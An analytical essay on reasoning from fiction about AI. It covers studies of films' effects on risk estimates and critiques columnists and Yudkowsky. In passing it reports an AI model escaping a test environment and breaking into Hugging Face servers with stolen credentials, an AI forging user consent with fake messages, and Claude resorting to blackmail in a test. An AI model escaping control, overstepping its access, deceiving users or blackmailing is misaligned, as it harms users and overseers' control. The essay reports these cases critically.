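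Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little since 1945. The main exception was that far fewer expected to survive one. On average, people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in a Chicago survey at one in two. With such a large gap between two cities, a before-and-after poll could reliably detect a film's effect on estimates only if that effect were large.

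Studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change brings on a new ice age within days, found conflicting effects on people's estimates. Anthony Leiserowitz (2004) found that Americans who had seen the film were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't, and thought its effects more likely. People choose which films to see, so some of this difference may have existed beforehand. Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) surveyed British cinema audiences and found that viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. The film seems to have frightened them while making such events seem fictional. Researchers who measure only worry, or only support for a policy, can therefore miss a change in people's estimates or even get its direction wrong.

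### Killer robots, Skynet and invented futures

Most research on fiction and AI has this same limitation, because it measures attitudes. On the politics site Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Using that name did not increase opposition to the weapons. Half the participants answered questions about science fiction films before giving their opinion and half answered them afterwards, but the order made no significant difference in the sample as a whole.

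The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more, especially if they were asked about the films first. Young and Carpenter conclude that fiction matters only to a small group who have seen a lot of it. They may be right, but these people chose to watch science fiction, and whatever drew them to it may also have shaped their views on weapons. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, though it comes from a subgroup.

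Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested whether film images change support for AI among 1,936 American adults. Some saw pictures of Ultron, a murderous AI from a Marvel film, and of a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the network that starts the war in the Terminator films. Others saw voice assistants, friendly household robots or no picture. Everyone then rated their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. The pictures alone made no significant difference to the ratings.

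The pictures did matter a little when combined with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with a sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with a sentence about AI improving lives. Seeing a still picture in a survey is very different from watching a two-hour film, so this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky. It does count against the idea that a reminder of *The Terminator* is enough to turn people against AI.

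The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors did use a full-length film. Participants who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than those who watched a control film. This fits Yudkowsky's point about the Borg, that viewers form a category from things they have seen only on a screen. But the category wasn't hostile here, since viewers with a clearer understanding also linked such robots more closely to their idea of themselves.

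In one survey, from February 2024, researchers did ask 1,015 American adults how likely people were to develop technology for uploading human minds to computers and for making other planets habitable. Those who felt more immersed when they watched science fiction thought both more likely, but the differences were small. Each extra point of immersion, on a scale from 0 to 3, went with a likelihood rating 0.09 points higher for uploading and 0.16 points higher for planets, also out of 3. Watching more science fiction had no direct link with either estimate once the researchers allowed for immersion. As with the killer robots, the causation could run the other way, because people who expect such technology may find the films more absorbing.

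The largest effects come from invented scenarios tailored to the reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which personalized AI-generated scenarios related a distant policy risk to the reader's own life. On satellite cybersecurity, these scenarios shifted attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with an expert's text, and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. On science funding, the shifts were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one was not statistically significant.

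The gap may exist because people already had settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If so, fiction should have more influence on subjects people have hardly thought about, as advanced AI was for most people in 2007. Specific details also sometimes made a scenario less convincing rather than more. One participant, for example, refused to believe in a 14-month wait for cancer treatment.

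### Coming to mind, shifting estimates and resisting correction

Yudkowsky does not distinguish between three claims: that fiction comes to mind easily, that it shifts people's estimates, and that people can't correct for it. There is good evidence for the first, at least when the subject is AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest about the future of AI and robots. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. Asked to imagine a very bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The students found good futures much harder to describe, and mostly mentioned smart homes and robots that did the housework. Those in the second round of interviews, after the release of ChatGPT, relied less on films because they had used AI themselves.

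It is much less clear that fiction shifts estimates. Most of the students rejected the films as predictions but expected milder versions of the same problems, often putting the worst of them 100 to 200 years away. These answers fit anchoring, in which people start from the film and adjust until the answer sounds reasonable, but they also fit a sensible belief that films exaggerate real problems. Telling the two apart would require people who had never come across these stories. Such people may be hard to find; one student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

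Correcting for fiction is difficult, but the claim that people can't do it is too strong. In the anchoring studies that Yudkowsky cites, telling people to ignore the anchor helped little or not at all, and having to answer quickly strengthened its effect. People usually denied that the anchor had influenced them. Similarly, eight students in Budapest said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had referred to it. A few other students had become more positive about AI because the films seemed unfairly negative to them, which was a correction, though perhaps too large a one.

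The best evidence on correction comes from research on factual errors in stories and films. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues (2003) had people read short stories containing errors, and the readers later repeated some of them on a general knowledge test. Andrew Butler and colleagues (2009) showed students clips from historical films along with accurate texts on the same events. Where the two disagreed, the students often remembered the film's version a week later. A general warning that such films contain mistakes did little to help, but a warning about the particular mistake greatly reduced these errors. A historian can give that kind of specific warning about a film set in the past, but nobody can yet do so for a film about the future of AI, because nobody yet knows which parts are wrong.

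## Who makes the error in the debate about AI: those who raise the alarm, those who dismiss it, or both?

Yudkowsky never says outright in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that he is warning both sides of the argument about AI, though readers often take the essay that way, on the grounds that films frighten some people and reassure others without good reason. Most of his cases involve fear. Someone remembers *The Terminator* and expects nuclear war, or thinks of the Borg and expects brain implants to make people cold. The exception is an exchange about Vernor Vinge's novel, in which somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal to doubt that brain-computer interfaces would increase intelligence much.

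That one case shows that the mistake can lead to either conclusion. The person who cited Blumenthal treated a story as a record of what happened, just as someone who cites *The Terminator* does, but in this story the technology was a disappointment.

Yudkowsky thought Hollywood films taught people to fear the wrong thing. His remarks on *The Matrix* suggest that films can frighten people and still leave them too calm, because people could see a long war against robots coming and might win it. In 2007 he was trying to get people to take advanced AI more seriously, so his complaint about Hollywood was not neutral between alarm and dismissal.

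Some people make a different mistake and reject an idea because it sounds like a film plot. Yudkowsky barely touches on this, mentioning absurdity bias only in passing. The best example is the commenter whose talks on killing machines in space sounded like science fiction to some listeners. The commenter called this reaction a variant of absurdity bias and added that many threats to human survival strike people as science fiction anyway, so a speaker may get this reaction without mentioning a novel.

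### Why neither conclusion follows

"It happened in the film, so it may happen" is a mistake, even though it claims only a possibility, because it treats the film as evidence. James Cameron needed a frightening enemy for *The Terminator* (1984) whether or not real machines would ever turn on people. His film can legitimately suggest that possibility, but it can't noticeably raise the probability that it will happen.

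A detailed film plot will almost certainly never happen in full, but its separate parts can still be likely. Suppose a plot has ten details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, and one is that an AI acts against its makers' wishes. That detail is still likely, so people are wrong to dismiss it by saying "It is a film plot, so it will not happen." Someone who refutes the whole plot of *The Terminator* has ruled out the time travel but has not shown that AI won't be dangerous.

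A more careful version of this argument is that writers choose drama over probability, so anything that appears in a film is perhaps less likely than average. This turns Bostrom's good-story bias into a rule, and it has some merit. But a person who already knows that an event would be dramatic learns nothing more about its probability from hearing that someone has filmed it. Novelists are also sometimes right. One commenter under the essay mentions John Brunner, who predicted computer worms.

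### Skynet Day

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. People began calling 22 July "Skynet Day". In *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026) begin by saying that Cameron "did warn us". They write that four decades later, Skynet "looks more like a forecast". They compare the incident to the moments when the alien queen in *Aliens* learns to use an elevator and the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* work out how to open a door, and ask, "Have we learned nothing since then?"

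This is very close to the reply about Alpha Centauri that Yudkowsky imagined. People can learn from an event only if it took place, and velociraptors have opened doors only in fiction. Calling Cameron's story a forecast is also too generous. In it, a military network becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike and kills three billion people. The July incident resembles this only in that an AI did something its makers hadn't expected. Anyone who counts that as a successful prediction should also count everything the story got wrong.

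To their credit, Kellman and Bahr make much of the correction themselves. They say that Skynet is not at hand and that Cameron probably wasn't trying to warn anyone. Legend has it that he got the idea from a fever dream. If so, we learn almost nothing from the film even about what he expected in 1984. His later statements are better evidence of his opinion. In 2023, for example, he called the weaponization of AI "the biggest danger". This is a real person's view, and it should carry as much weight as any film director's view of military technology.

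The article also includes a harmless use of the film. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", meaning that machines might become able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on rules for them. Selva took only the name from the film, and his question would be the same without it.

In September, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) went further in *Cineplexity*, an NPR discussion of killer AI in cinema whose title includes the words "Hollywood saw it coming". They say in the introduction that these works now "feel more real than ever". The news probably does make them feel more real, but the films add nothing to the evidence from the news. The July breach is evidence about AI, and it would have been just as serious if Cameron had never made *The Terminator*.

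### The columnists' replies

That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Several columnists replied, and all those discussed here mention *The Terminator*, though neither researcher does in the remarks the columnists quote.

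Lowry (2026), in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, argues that apocalyptic scenarios are implausible partly because people have seen how the film ends and so are unlikely to be foolish enough to give AI custody of nuclear weapons. This is cleverer than saying that it's only a film, because it requires only that real people watched the film and became more careful, which is possible. But Lowry offers no evidence that they did, and the surveys on *The Day After* give little reason to expect so much from one film. The rules on who may launch the weapons would be much better evidence, but he doesn't discuss them. His argument also covers only one route to disaster, and he goes on to consider others, such as killer robots and a deadly virus.

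Later, Lowry treats the film as history. He says people could presumably unplug an AI that had no physical agency, then adds that Skynet decided humans were a threat only after they tried to deactivate it. Skynet's reaction counts against his argument only if it is a fact about how machines behave. Yudkowsky made the same slip when he protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware.

In the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut also writes that nobody in "Terminator" could switch the system off because there wasn't a single plug to pull, and that a new system called Legion soon replaced the old one. Legion comes from a 2019 sequel, so whether humans can unplug a hostile AI depends on which film one has in mind, a problem that real precedents don't have.

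Most of Lowry's other arguments don't depend on the film. His best is that it's hard to see how a hostile AI would kill everyone, since it would have to do something in the physical world. Anyone who gives extinction a high probability should answer this. He also doubts that the United States could trust a deal with China to slow down research, and he thinks AI will be necessary for defence against malicious AI. These last two are reasons to think that nobody can or should stop AI development, and they would hold even if the danger were great. His weakest argument is that a chatbot that gets basic maths wrong can't carry out an apocalypse. He undercuts it by conceding that the frontier models in the companies' labs are much more powerful.

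The summary line of The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to dismissing an idea because it is a film plot. It says that science fiction sometimes predicts correctly, but that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator". That is true, but Coxon and Hubinger hadn't claimed that we were.

Greenhut uses the film both to reassure readers, mostly in the headline, and to alarm them. In the column he describes a report by a British group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 1,664 incidents of lost control over AI in 2026. In one, an AI simulated the user's consent by inserting fake messages into a conversation, then told the user that the user had written them. Greenhut thinks the report reads like the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware. The comparison adds drama, but forged consent is worrying enough by itself, and it suggests quite different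 precautions from a robot war.

His reasons for staying calm have nothing to do with the film. He writes that all technologies have good and bad aspects, and that legislators who struggle to modernize the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles have no hope of controlling systems that their own creators don't understand. The second point is an odd reason to stay calm, because it gives us reason to doubt that regulation will work.

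Michael Hiltzik (2026) makes neither mistake in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*. He says that people once associated the extinction scenario chiefly with the *Terminator* films, but he traces its current version to real hacking incidents. He argues that humans were responsible for those incidents, and he says OpenAI deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

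He also cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who describes predictions of extinction as prophecies that rest on untestable assumptions. Vermeer and his colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate change as possible routes to extinction. They couldn't rule extinction out, but they found that all three routes required human action and that anyone attempting them would face significant constraints.

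Hiltzik also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects to describing the July breach as rogue agents escaping from their cages. Her point resembles Yudkowsky's about framing. People who hear about an escape ask what the agents wanted, when it may be more useful to ask who contained them so badly. But Hiltzik's argument is more useful for assigning blame than for measuring danger, because human carelessness can still cause a very large accident.

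By late November, *Terminator* had become shorthand for fear of AI. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, guesses that everyone is now afraid "we're in a Terminator movie". He answers that today's AI needs electricity, hardware and constant maintenance from humans, who can turn it off whenever they like. This argument is about data centres and would be just as strong without the film. But starting from the film narrows what readers consider, as Yudkowsky warned. It makes them think of an AI that everybody wants to switch off, and they may overlook one that its owners prefer to keep running because it makes them money.

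### The charge against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky often writes fiction about AI, and critics have used his own argument against him. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs trained with anything like today's methods would develop alien preferences and would kill everyone once they were powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. The chapter with the main argument contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, but almost no empirical research.

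One of Barnett and colleagues' examples fits the phrase "fictional evidence" well, though they don't use it. To answer the objection that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to enslaved dragons, which would roast their captors once grown, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That seems right, because the comparison explains what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about AI without giving any reason to believe it.

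The critics have a stake in the debate, since they run Mechanize and say people accuse the company's work of leading to the end of the world. They acknowledge that an online appendix to the book lists six kinds of real misbehaviour by AI systems, but they consider all six human rather than alien. One reader defended the book's approach on the grounds that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. The reader argued that arguments about such behaviour therefore have to be logical, and that it is "silly" to reply that there is no empirical evidence.

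This defends the argument about training, which would remain in the book without the story of Sable. Barnett and colleagues in effect accept this, because they spend much of their essay answering that argument directly. For example, they say that evolution can only adjust an animal's genes, while training adjusts every part of a neural network. The book doesn't infer extinction from what Sable does, so it doesn't commit the fallacy in its plain form.

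How the story of Sable affects readers' estimates is a separate question, and an awkward one given Yudkowsky's own essay. He wrote in 2007 that any influence on judgment other than evidence tends to do damage, and asked, "why invite the vampire into your house?" Readers know that Sable is fictional, but that doesn't answer the objection, because they also know that *The Terminator* is fictional.

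Readers on LessWrong explicitly accused another of Yudkowsky's works from 2025, the dialogue "On Fleshling Safety", of generalizing from fictional evidence. In it, two machines called Klurl and Trapaucius discuss whether the fleshlings, primitive creatures on a distant planet, could ever become dangerous. Trapaucius is sure they will be simple and obedient. Klurl keeps suggesting ways they might not be, which the reader gradually recognizes as facts about human beings, and the machines then reach the planet, which is Earth.

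Klurl's guesses are very specific, and they come true because Yudkowsky already knew how humans had turned out. One reader called this "cheating evidence into play" and a case of generalizing from fictional evidence. The reader wrote a parody in which two characters wait for a machine to produce a random number. One fears it will be 8,888,888,888, and the other gives a series of silly reasons why it won't be. The number comes up, and the character who feared it takes the credit, having shown only that the other's reasons were bad.

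Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that its examples come from real life and so are about the least fictional Yudkowsky could have chosen. This reader thought Klurl doesn't predict any of them, but only says that Trapaucius shouldn't rule them out. The reader also argued that whether a story is fair depends on how things usually go. A story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair, but one in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is not, even though people do pray and do win lotteries. The reader granted that the coincidence was large and might make some readers think the future is more predictable than it is.

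Each of them is right about a different claim. If Trapaucius says a certain outcome is impossible, one real case refutes him, even if it appears in a story. But the dialogue can't show that such outcomes are likely, because Yudkowsky picked the planet. He also picked the opponent, and another commenter noted that people who trust today's AI don't argue like Trapaucius. He thinks obedience comes naturally to any mind, while they argue that a particular training method has produced it in a particular model.

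### Stories as a cause

Stories may also influence AI itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude resorted to blackmail, and in May 2026 the company suggested that stories about evil AI had helped to shape this behaviour. This is plausible, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including science fiction, and a model given a familiar plot may continue it. If Anthropic is right, developers have good reason to care about the stories in their training data, and knowing what a model was trained on would be some evidence about what it might do. But that evidence would come from the training and the tests, not from the plots, which are invented and can't show how often a model will follow them or whether more training would stop it.

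Fiction can affect people's behaviour in the same way. A commenter under the 2007 essay mentioned NPR reports that the television series *24*, whose hero tortures suspects, had influenced the techniques of real military interrogators. Even if it did, the series was not evidence that torture works.
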